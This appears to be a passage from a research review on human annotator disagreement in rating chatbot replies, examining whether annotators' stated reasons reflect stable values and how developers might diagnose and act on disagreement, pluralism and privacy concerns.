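Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether people explain their ratings in a consistent way. If annotators made up their reasons each time, their explanations should have little in common beyond the texts they describe. The study used VariErrNLI, the dataset in which four annotators judged whether a passage supports a statement and explained each label, and a second dataset in which four annotators scored how closely two sentences were related.

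The researchers turned each label and explanation into a vector and removed much of what came from the passage itself. They then tested whether a classifier could identify which of the four VariErrNLI annotators a vector came from, using passages left out of its training. It was right about 57% of the time from a single explanation, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers averaged the vectors for 50 explanations by the same person, accuracy rose to 96%. Averaging helps because the topics of the explanations differ and tend to cancel out, while the annotator's habits remain.

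Some of those habits are purely stylistic. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used words such as "might" and self-references most often. Simple features like these identified who wrote a single explanation 50% of the time. Sarumi and colleagues, who worked with the same annotators, likewise note that people may express similar decisions with different structures and levels of detail.

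But style is probably not the only difference between the annotators. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that the simple features could predict, the classifier still identified annotators almost perfectly from groups of explanations. The annotators also seemed to approach the task differently. For example, some checked for evidence more strictly or were quicker to object that a passage left something unspecified. Since the vectors included the labels, part of the pattern may also come from one annotator choosing "neutral" more often than the others.

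A strict demand for evidence is a stable way of reading the task, closer to a requirement than to a value. The annotators judged what one sentence implies about another, so they had little occasion to express values such as loyalty or autonomy. The study had four annotators per dataset and didn't test them on a different kind of task, so it can't show whether someone who demands evidence here would also demand it from a chatbot giving family advice.

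A model can also get better at imitating how a person explains her labels without getting better at predicting them. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate each annotator, then gave it extra training to prefer that annotator's explanations over those of others who had chosen the same label. Another model, asked to match each imitation to one of the four annotators, was right 30.0% of the time before the extra training and 32.8% after it. The imitations' accuracy in predicting the annotator's label fell from 63.8% to 62.7%. The extra training was not designed to improve predictions, since it compared only explanations for the same label. Still, the result shows why a recognisable way of explaining is not enough to establish that a person's reasons guide her ratings.

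### Ratings with no settled judgement behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues question the third condition, starting from two findings about opinions and decisions. In 1964, Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, answered almost at random, which suggested they had no real opinion on it. He called such answers non-attitudes. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, more people choose a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate.

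Ghafouri and colleagues rank ratings by how much they reveal about the annotator's values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing. Constructed preferences reveal something, because the considerations behind them may matter to the annotator, but a different wording could bring other considerations to mind. Genuine preferences reveal the most and should remain stable over time and across wordings, although even these may not be fully formed. Ratings can also be measurement artifacts, which come from a fault in the task or a failure to read the reply.

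To tell these apart, the researchers propose checking whether an annotator rates consistently when she sees the same item again, when its wording changes, when two replies swap places, and when several items involve the same value. None of these checks would reveal that two annotators consistently mean different things by "helpful", such as "informative" and "emotionally supportive". A rationale could reveal this, because an annotator can explain what she means by a word even if she can't identify everything that influenced her.

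The team searched PRISM for repeated ratings and found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical reply, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They then judged which category each case belonged to.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
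| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but not fully formed | 1 | Agreement that the leader of an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 |

These numbers do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the team selected the cases for their inconsistency. Eighteen of the 44 involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and only four involved contested values, the judgements that worry the researchers most. The researchers also categorised cases by whether they could imagine a stable preference about the content, which largely explains why all 18 generic exchanges counted as non-attitudes. Some of the scores may have swung because PRISM participants saw up to four replies at once, so the same greeting could score 100 beside worse replies and 10 beside better ones.

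To study the effect of changes in wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

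Only one researcher decided that the requests in each pair were equivalent, and that judgement is open to dispute. The first reactor prompt mentioned ignoring alarms, while the second asked how to maximise power output. Annotators rated the first almost 15 points higher on average, so many of them may have seen a real difference in danger. For the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

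### The 18.6% of verdicts that changed

The most striking figure in Ghafouri and colleagues' argument is that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency without repeated prompts, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings.

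A value well below 1 means an annotator rates prompts on the same theme more alike than random prompts, while a value near 1 means the theme makes no difference. The researchers split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the whole group, and checked whether most of the five rated a prompt above 50.

Their appendix reports that the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%. Adding the two counts gives 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the published 18.6% but includes changes caused by removing the more consistent annotators. The researchers don't give a denominator, so it is unclear how they got 18.6%, and 11.3% is the safer estimate of the effect of removing the less consistent half.

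Some verdicts would change whichever half of the annotators Li and colleagues removed. They chose borderline prompts, with 64% intended to fall in the middle three of 11 levels of harm, so many average ratings may be close enough to 50 that a small change would move them across it. The researchers don't report how many verdicts change when the annotators are split at random, which would show how many of the 17 changes have anything to do with inconsistency.

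They also state that filtering shifts the average rating by 13.2 points, with the more consistent annotators giving higher harm ratings. But 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one shifts the overall average by half that, 6.6 points.

More fundamentally, the measure can penalise careful annotators, because a theme can include both mild and severe prompts. Someone who rates three prompts about self-harm 10, 50 and 90 may be distinguishing a request for safety information from one for a method, while someone who gives all three a 90 may be reacting to the topic. The first person's ratings vary more within the theme, so she may well count as less consistent. This could also help explain why the "consistent" annotators gave harsher ratings.

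Inconsistency also varied more between themes than between people (variance of 0.036 versus 0.008), so removing annotators addresses the smaller source of variation. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether doing so would improve a reward model. Neither demographic labels nor psychological questionnaires predicted inconsistency to any useful degree.

Their evidence does support the weaker claim that some ratings reflect little underlying opinion. A person who gives "Hi there!" a 10 and later a 100 could probably explain both, and neither explanation would reveal a value. But the average annotator's inconsistency was clearly below 1, so most people's ratings had some structure. The data also include too few repeated judgements about contested values to show how often people make up such judgements on the spot.

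### What annotators read before they choose

A record of what an annotator read can show whether her stated reason is possible. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people to choose the more helpful of two chatbot replies. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. The researchers blurred the text except where the participant moved the mouse, so they could record what each person read, for how long and in what order.

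Participants skipped an average of about 22 words in the reply they rejected and 16 in the reply they chose, mostly towards the end. The researchers suspect that people recognise a poor reply early and see no need to finish it. If so, their rationales can only describe the part they read. An annotator who complains that a reply never mentions the risks may not have reached the sentence that mentions them.

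In 54% of cases, participants returned to the prompt or a reply after reading something else. They went back to the reply they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25.4%. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen reply last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check, but the mouse data would look the same if participants had already decided and were collecting reasons for their choice.

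Annotators who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed switched more between the two replies and read slightly more slowly. This fits the idea that some choices are less settled than others, although difficult pairs could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement. The blurred text also made reading slower and less natural.

After each choice, participants ticked one of five listed reasons. Those who gave the same reason were not clearly more likely to agree (p = 0.055). This is a weak test of reasons, because one of the options, "More Helpful", only repeats the question participants had been asked. Reading time does not directly measure approval either. One participant spent a long time on an odd claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose the reply that contained it.

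### Causes and standards

The evidence so far concerns two claims that a researcher might make about a rationale. One is that the reason caused the rating. The other is that it states a standard the annotator thinks a good reply should meet. If the tone caused annotator A's rating of 2, she is wrong that loyalty did, but she may still sincerely believe that a chatbot should take family obligations seriously.

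Factors that annotators don't endorse can also influence their ratings. Suppose an annotator discovers that she has been giving lower ratings to replies in a regional dialect. She may be ashamed of this and reject dialect as a standard.

The stocking experiment undermines only the claim that people's stated reasons cause their choices. Shoppers who praised the knit presumably wanted well-made stockings, even though the knit couldn't explain why they chose one pair over an identical one. The experiment with reversed moral statements is more worrying, because someone who argues for both sides of a question within a few minutes may not have a stable standard on it.

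Which claim matters depends on what the developer wants from annotators. To predict how people will react to a new reply, the developer needs to know what causes their ratings, including influences they would disown. In the third role that Coyne distinguishes, annotators have the authority to decide how a chatbot should behave, so the standards they endorse matter more. A citizen can give a good argument for a law even if her upbringing explains why she supports it.

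### Testing a rationale

The most direct way to test whether a stated reason caused a rating is to change the feature the annotator named and see whether the rating changes. In an invented example, 200 annotators have rejected the advice to stop lending and given loyalty as their reason. Later, each rates a randomly chosen version of a reply to a similar request. The four versions differ in their advice and tone.

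| Advice | Average rating, curt tone | Average rating, warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop lending | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Help him in another way | 2.3 | 3.9 |

Changing the advice to respect the family tie raises the rating by only 0.3, while changing the tone raises it by 1.6. In this case, tone mattered far more than loyalty, even though the annotators cited loyalty as their reason. If the numbers were reversed, they would support the stated reason. Each person should rate only one version, because an annotator who sees both may choose ratings that fit her earlier explanation.

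Predicting new ratings from the reasons given for earlier ones is less direct but easier to do on a large scale, as long as the researcher avoids label leakage. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests comparing A's explanations with those of strangers, who could read her past ratings and the replies, then write the reasons they would expect her to give. If their guesses predict her new ratings as well as her own explanations do, A has no special knowledge of her reasons that helps predict her ratings. Even if her explanations predict better, loyalty may only be associated with the real cause, so the researcher would still need to change the named feature to be sure.

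Asking an annotator again later tests whether she has a settled judgement or standard. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents per rating, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings would cost $250. The researcher should ask again for the reason as well as the rating. If A gives another 2 but now objects to the tone, she may have had both reasons or made one up. If she cites loyalty both times, that supports the claim that she endorses it, but she could also be repeating a familiar phrase or be mistaken both times about what caused her rating.

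To test endorsement more directly, the researcher can show A the value inferred from her ratings or rationale and ask whether it describes how she thinks replies should be judged. Her agreement alone is weak evidence. In Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), 39 students all received the same personality description, believed it was written for them individually, and rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. The researcher should therefore mix A's profile with those of other annotators and ask her to choose the one that fits best, without telling her which is hers. The researcher should also show her a case in which following the value could do harm, such as one involving a brother who has already gambled away two loans, and ask whether she still wants the chatbot to put family first.

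## Acting on the reasons behind disagreement

Two annotators can reject the same reply for reasons that call for different responses. If one misread the instructions, the developer should explain the task better. If the other rejected the reply because it conflicts with her values, better instructions won't change her mind, and somebody has to decide how much those values should influence the chatbot.

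### Three sources of disagreement and their remedies

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement about whether an AI output is safe. An operational failure occurs when an annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out badly, and it calls for better training and quality control. Policy ambiguity occurs when the written rules allow more than one reading, and it calls for clearer rules. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a reply may quote a slur to teach people about it. Value pluralism occurs when annotators hold different views about what is harmful, and it requires developers to deliberate about how to accommodate those views.

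Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. The sources of disagreement they list include error, ambiguity and subjectivity, which roughly match the three above, and two more. One is an item that contains too little information, and the remedy is to supply more or drop the item. The other is the wrong kind of annotator, such as a language model answering a question about what people prefer.

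For conflicts of values, Harvey and colleagues suggest improving the instructions or the rating categories, while Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberation. The choice depends on the annotators' role. If their job is to apply the company's standards, the developer can instruct them to put the user's wishes before family obligations, and much of the disagreement may disappear. But by doing this, the developer decides the conflict in favour of autonomy.

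Oesterling and colleagues accept that the line between an ambiguous rule and a conflict of values is often blurred. Their example is a policy that requires outputs to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who clarifies this wording has to choose whose understanding of freedom or equality takes precedence.

The wrong response to disagreement can harm annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers often treated low agreement as error, then rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. If the instructions were unclear, this was unfair and couldn't solve the problem, because the next annotators would read the same instructions.

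Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested whether remedies work better when matched to the source of the problem. People rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. The researchers measured how unsure each person was about an item separately from how far people's judgements differed. They added context to items people were unsure about, and for items people disagreed on, a new group discussed the item and produced guidelines.

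Context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for the most ambiguous tenth of word pairs and 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for the most disputed tenth of word pairs and 11.2% for the most disputed tenth of comments. But adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. In a simulation, choosing between context and guidelines item by item reduced both ambiguity and disagreement, whereas using only one of them everywhere reduced one and increased the other. The advantage was not statistically significant once Chen and Zhang included the items that received neither, so the case for targeting is strongest for the most uncertain items.

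Some teams try to remove ambiguity from their guidelines before annotation starts. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find gaps in the guidelines before five annotators labelled each item. All five gave different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the researchers take as evidence that the remaining disagreement did not come from unclear guidelines. This is weak evidence, because a rule with two plausible readings would split the annotators into two groups and rarely produce five different labels.

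### Inferring each annotator's rules

Oesterling and colleagues wanted to diagnose disagreements without asking annotators for reasons. They argue that explanations take a lot of annotators' time, are hard to compare when everyone writes in their own words, and may be inaccurate, as Nisbett and Wilson found. Their annotator policy models instead use each annotator's past ratings to infer the rules she seems to follow.

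The method starts with a list of concepts. GPT-4o picked out safety-relevant words and phrases from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and chatbot replies. The researchers removed near-duplicates and had GPT-4o summarise clusters of related phrases, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. Another model then marked which concepts each text contained, averaging about ten per text. The concepts are meant to describe what a text contains, such as a weapon, not whether the text is harmful.

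The researchers then fitted a simple model to each annotator's "safe" and "unsafe" labels. One version adds up the evidence:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ w_j c_j)), with every w_j ≥ 0.

Here c_j is 1 if the text contains concept j and 0 if it doesn't, w_j is the weight of that concept for this annotator, and b is a constant. Since no weight can be negative, a concept can only make a text look less safe. The other version learns a list of rules. One such model of GPT-4o's own labels predicts "unsafe" if a reply mentions weaponry, or if it mentions both drug types and an exchange of goods or services.

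A researcher can compare two annotators by listing the rules that only one of them seems to follow. To test this method, the team told GPT-4o to label texts as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. As expected, the rules unique to Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those unique to Bob's all concerned weapons.

The study's abstract reports an accuracy above 80%, but this is for predicting the labels of language models, and only five of the 20 detailed results are that high. The team tested both versions on five language models and two datasets, and accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%. The rule lists caught only 47% to 78% of the replies that the language models had labelled unsafe. Accuracy was between 76% and 91% for the datasets' original human labels, but these are one set of labels per dataset, and the researchers report no accuracy for individual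 human annotators.

They also tested whether the inferred concepts caused the labels. GPT-4o edited unsafe replies to remove the concepts a model had identified, and the language model that had labelled each reply then judged the edited version. Many labels changed to "safe", and most of the new labels matched the policy models' predictions.

However, some edits changed far more than one concept. Instructions for shipping a bomb became instructions for shipping a gift, which almost any annotator would accept. In other cases, GPT-4o left the content alone and added a disclaimer. A stricter test would also edit replies using a different annotator's rules. Those edits should change fewer labels if the rules are specific to each annotator.

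### Three patterns among human annotators

The team then used a part of DICES in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. They made a new list of 54 concepts, including descriptions of behaviour such as "model: changing the subject". They compared the rules inferred for each person with rules inferred from safety experts' labels and found three patterns.

Some annotators rejected conversations in which the user said something harmful and the chatbot responded safely. The task was to judge only the chatbot's response, so Oesterling and colleagues classify this as an operational failure. Others rejected responses that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Still others rejected responses that asked follow-up questions about harmful topics, which could encourage the user to continue. The experts considered both kinds of response safe, but the researchers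 think these annotators had a point, because the policy didn't clearly cover these cases.

Ratings alone can't confirm this diagnosis. An annotator who rejects a friendly response to a racist remark may have forgotten that she was supposed to judge only the chatbot, or she may have understood the task and think it is harmful to be friendly to someone who has just said something racist. The same rule would fit either case. An annotator may also reject a change of subject because the policy is vague or because she firmly believes that silence condones prejudice.

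Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models can show what annotators disagree about but not why, and they suggest collecting explanations as a next step. Researchers could use the inferred rules to choose which conversations to ask annotators about. The annotators' answers could then show whether the disagreement comes from the instructions, the policy or a conflict of values.

The researchers also compared demographic groups by fitting a model to each group's majority labels. Millennials had a rule that older annotators lacked, against kind responses that changed the subject after a false claim. It applied to a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot spoke warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. College-educated annotators rejected a different response that seemed to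 recommend tea for a cough, while people with a high school education or less accepted it.

To check whether such rules reflect real differences, the team took the conversations that one group rejected and another accepted, and calculated the share covered by the first group's unique rules but not by any shared rule. If women rejected 20 conversations that men accepted, and the women's unique rules alone covered 12 of them, the share would be 60%. The team reports that unique rules tended to cover these disagreements, though less so for White annotators.

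This doesn't show that demographic groups have distinct values. Two randomly chosen groups would also have different majorities on some conversations, and the method might find rules to distinguish them too. The researchers report no comparison with random groups. They also warn against using the group results to predict what any individual will think, which fits the earlier evidence that labels rarely improve predictions for new annotators.

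The group models are more useful for showing what a majority vote discards. Most groups had rules covering conversations that the group rejected but the overall majority accepted. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so a developer can see everything any group considers harmful. But the rules can only make a response less acceptable, so adding them can only make the policy stricter. If a minority thinks frank advice about sex is fine and the majority doesn't, this method gives the minority no influence.

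### From ratings to a remedy for one disputed reply

In an invented example, 100 annotators judge the chatbot's advice to stop lending money to a brother. The written rule is "The reply must not pressure the user." The annotators reject the reply 54 to 46. A majority vote would label it unacceptable, and a model trained on that label would learn to avoid such advice.

The developer instead asks every annotator for a reason immediately after the rating. Two coders who can't see the ratings sort the answers.

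| Reason | Annotators | Verdict | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He shouldn't look for excuses to drop his brother" | 14 | Reject | Misread task: judged the user |
| "Telling him to stop is pressure" | 16 | Reject | Ambiguous rule |
| "Family comes first" | 18 | Reject | Value: loyalty |
| "It should have asked how much is owed" | 6 | Reject | Requirement: facts before advice |
| "It's advice, not pressure" | 16 | Accept | Ambiguous rule |
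| "He has a right to say no" | 30 | Accept | Value: autonomy |

Only 18 of the 54 people who rejected the reply cited loyalty. Recording the 54% to 46% split instead of only the winning label would not have revealed this. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) similarly found that vote shares in three datasets preserved how often annotators chose each label but lost the patterns that had produced the disagreement.

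Next, the developer checks the reasons on new replies chosen so that each explanation predicts a different verdict.

| New reply | If she judges the user | If she sees firm advice as pressure | If she puts loyalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe, polite answer to a cruel request | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Firm advice to cancel an unused gym membership | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| A mild suggestion that a woman not take in her elderly father | Accept | Accept | Reject |

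If some of the people who complained about pressure accept the firm advice about the gym but reject the mild suggestion about the father, their real objection was probably about loyalty. A clearer rule about pressure would not satisfy them.

Asking annotators to rate a few replies again later can help identify careless ratings, but such checks are rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported one. Repetition can't detect a consistent misreading, because an annotator who always judges the user instead of the reply will give the same answer twice.

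The developer now adds an example to the instructions and tells annotators to judge only the chatbot's reply. The developer also changes the rule to "The reply may give clear advice but must not use threats or guilt." When the annotators rate the original reply again, nine of the 14 who had judged the user accept it, as do 13 of the 16 who had complained about pressure. The other eight in these two groups still reject it, now citing loyalty. If nobody else changes their mind, the annotators accept the reply by 68 to 32, which reverses the first majority verdict.

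Six of the 32 still want the chatbot to ask how much the brother owes, and the developer can satisfy them by having it ask before giving advice. If that bothers nobody else, the result is 74 to 26, and all 26 object because of loyalty. A second majority vote would be fairer than the first, because everyone is now judging the same thing by the same rule. But following it would still mean ignoring the 26, and neither clearer instructions nor a clearer rule is likely to persuade them.

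### Deciding how to represent several values

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey 70 works related to building models that reflect varied human preferences. They separate what a model should do with disagreement from whose preferences it should reflect, and describe three possible aims.

A model can present the range of views, which the survey calls Overton pluralism. The chatbot would explain the case for refusing the brother and the case for helping him. In steerable pluralism, a model follows a perspective that someone specifies, so a user who puts family first would get advice on that basis. In distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as people do, so about 26% of its replies would favour loyalty. This approach makes sense for estimating public opinion but not for advising one man about his brother.

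Wu and Bodhwani could match only 29 of the 70 works to both a specific aim and a specific population. They counted 38 combinations of aim and population in these works, since some had more than one. Eighteen concerned distributional pluralism, 16 concerned steerable pluralism, and only four concerned the range of views. None of these four examined the range within a particular country or demographic group. The figures cover only works that met the survey's criteria, so other studies may have examined it.

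Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish measuring what people believe from deciding how a system should act. The 74 to 26 split is a measurement and doesn't determine whether a developer should follow the majority, present both views or give more weight to the people a reply might harm.

Giving every value group an equal say is not neutral either. If there is one group for loyalty and one for autonomy, each has half the influence. If a researcher splits the loyalty group into loyalty to parents and loyalty to siblings, loyalty gets two-thirds of the influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

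OpenAI's collective alignment project shows how one company made such decisions. Participants and a language model following the company's Model Spec ranked the same replies, and on average people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI divided the proposed changes into clarifications, where the existing principles already supported what participants wanted, and changes of principle, where they didn't. Internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, deferring others and rejecting the rest. They also considered risks that the ratings could not reveal, such as large-scale manipulation.

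A developer can give the public a larger role. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), from a team that included researchers at Anthropic, describes a process that identifies a target population, collects principles from it and trains a model on them. Choosing the population means deciding whose values count. A developer may also need to consult the public more than once. In an update on projects it had funded to gather public input, OpenAI reported that many teams saw opinions change often, even from day to day.

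### Labels for auditing and checks on value groups

Even if reasons explain ratings better than demographic labels do, a developer who stops recording labels risks not noticing when a group is missing. Wu and Bodhwani argue that demographic labels are most useful for defining and auditing the population whose preferences a model should reflect, and that nobody should assume each group has one typical view.

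Suppose the 100 annotators in the example include 15 people over sixty, nine of whom object because of loyalty, and 85 younger people, 17 of whom do. That gives the 26 objections. But if 30% of the chatbot's users are over sixty, the expected share among users is

0.30 × 9/15 + 0.70 × 17/85 = 0.18 + 0.14 = 32%.

The sample underestimates the loyalty objection by six percentage points because it includes too few older people. If the developer hadn't recorded age, nobody could have corrected this. The correction is still uncertain because the figure for older people comes from only 15 annotators and has a standard error of about 13 points. If there had been no older annotators, weighting could not have recovered their views, and the developer would have had to recruit some. That can be difficult. OpenAI's update reports that the digital divide makes some people hard to reach and can skew the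 results.

Demographic labels can also reveal errors that cancel out across groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that reverses these figures is badly wrong about both groups but still predicts the correct overall share, 50%. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra and colleagues (2026) use labels to examine how demographic groups apply a severity scale, so that they can help developers choose annotators and interpret their feedback.

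Inferred value groups need different checks, because a group can predict ratings well even if its members share no stable value and form no real community. A developer who treated the lenient annotators in Sorensen and colleagues' DICES groups as a community with shared values could consult people who have little in common.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether a group remains stable when researchers resample the data. A researcher could leave out a random fifth of the annotators, form the groups again and repeat this 100 times. If the same people rarely end up together, the group is probably an accident of the sample. They also recommend testing whether the groups help predict answers to new questions, and whether they do so better than demographic labels or a few earlier answers, and asking people whether the group's name describes what they care about. Their recommendations are sensible,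 but they didn't test how many published value groups would pass these checks.

### Cost, privacy and the power to interpret

Collecting reasons takes a lot of work. If five annotators rate each of 10,000 replies, explaining every rating means writing, reading and sorting 50,000 rationales. Chen and Zhang's approach suggests concentrating on the most uncertain cases. A developer could collect reasons for the 1,000 most disputed replies and for 200 random replies from the rest, which takes only 6,000 rationales. The random replies matter because annotators can also agree for a bad reason. As Harvey and colleagues point out, they may all misunderstand a concept in the same way. It would probably be best to have new annotators rate all 1,200 replies and explain their ratings, since the original annotators may have forgotten their reasons.

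Inferring values from existing ratings is cheaper, but it can reveal things that annotators never agreed to share. Sorensen and colleagues' groups, for example, largely matched political leanings. A person who rates chatbot replies for a small fee may not expect the company to guess her politics or religion. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and a value profile could well reveal them.

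The guess can also be wrong, as it was when annotator C ended up in the family loyalty group. If he doesn't know the profile exists, he can't correct it. A company could also use profiles to stop hiring annotators who cite loyalty. Agreement would rise, and the conflict of values would seem to have disappeared.

Asking annotators for reasons gives them more control over what they disclose than inferring their values does, although a comment such as "My own brother robbed me" may be more personal than any inferred profile. Developers who infer values should ask for consent, let annotators see and correct their profiles, and keep the profiles out of decisions about hiring and pay. They can also delete the link between names and profiles once they have formed the groups. This reduces the privacy risk, but a rare combination of demographic labels can still identify someone.

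Written reasons create a different kind of unfairness by favouring people who express themselves well. OpenAI reduced this problem in its collective alignment project by letting participants explain their choices in their native language. Developers can also count how many people share an objection instead of how much they write about it. OpenAI explains that in the related CoVal project, nobody else saw or rated the criteria a participant added. A second round in which others rated them would show whether a well-written criterion had wide support. Developers could also use inferred rules to find people who write little but reject the same replies as someone who explains her objection clearly.

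The people who sort the reasons also have considerable power, because how they classify a disagreement determines the response to it. A developer who dislikes the objection to changing the subject can call it a misreading and retrain the annotators, which will remove the objection from the ratings even if it was a serious moral view. Using a language model to interpret the answers doesn't remove this power. OpenAI tried both an automated method and a researcher's reading, and only the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with participants, so the proposals may not match what people meant.

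Annotators can help diagnose their disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators sorted their disagreements by source, and could mark one as a consequence of an earlier disagreement or as fitting no other category. A developer could similarly show the new rule to the 16 people who complained about pressure and ask whether it resolves their objection. If they say it doesn't, the developer should not record the problem as solved. People outside the company could also independently sort a sample of the reasons, to check whether "misread the task" has become a label for views the company would rather not hear.
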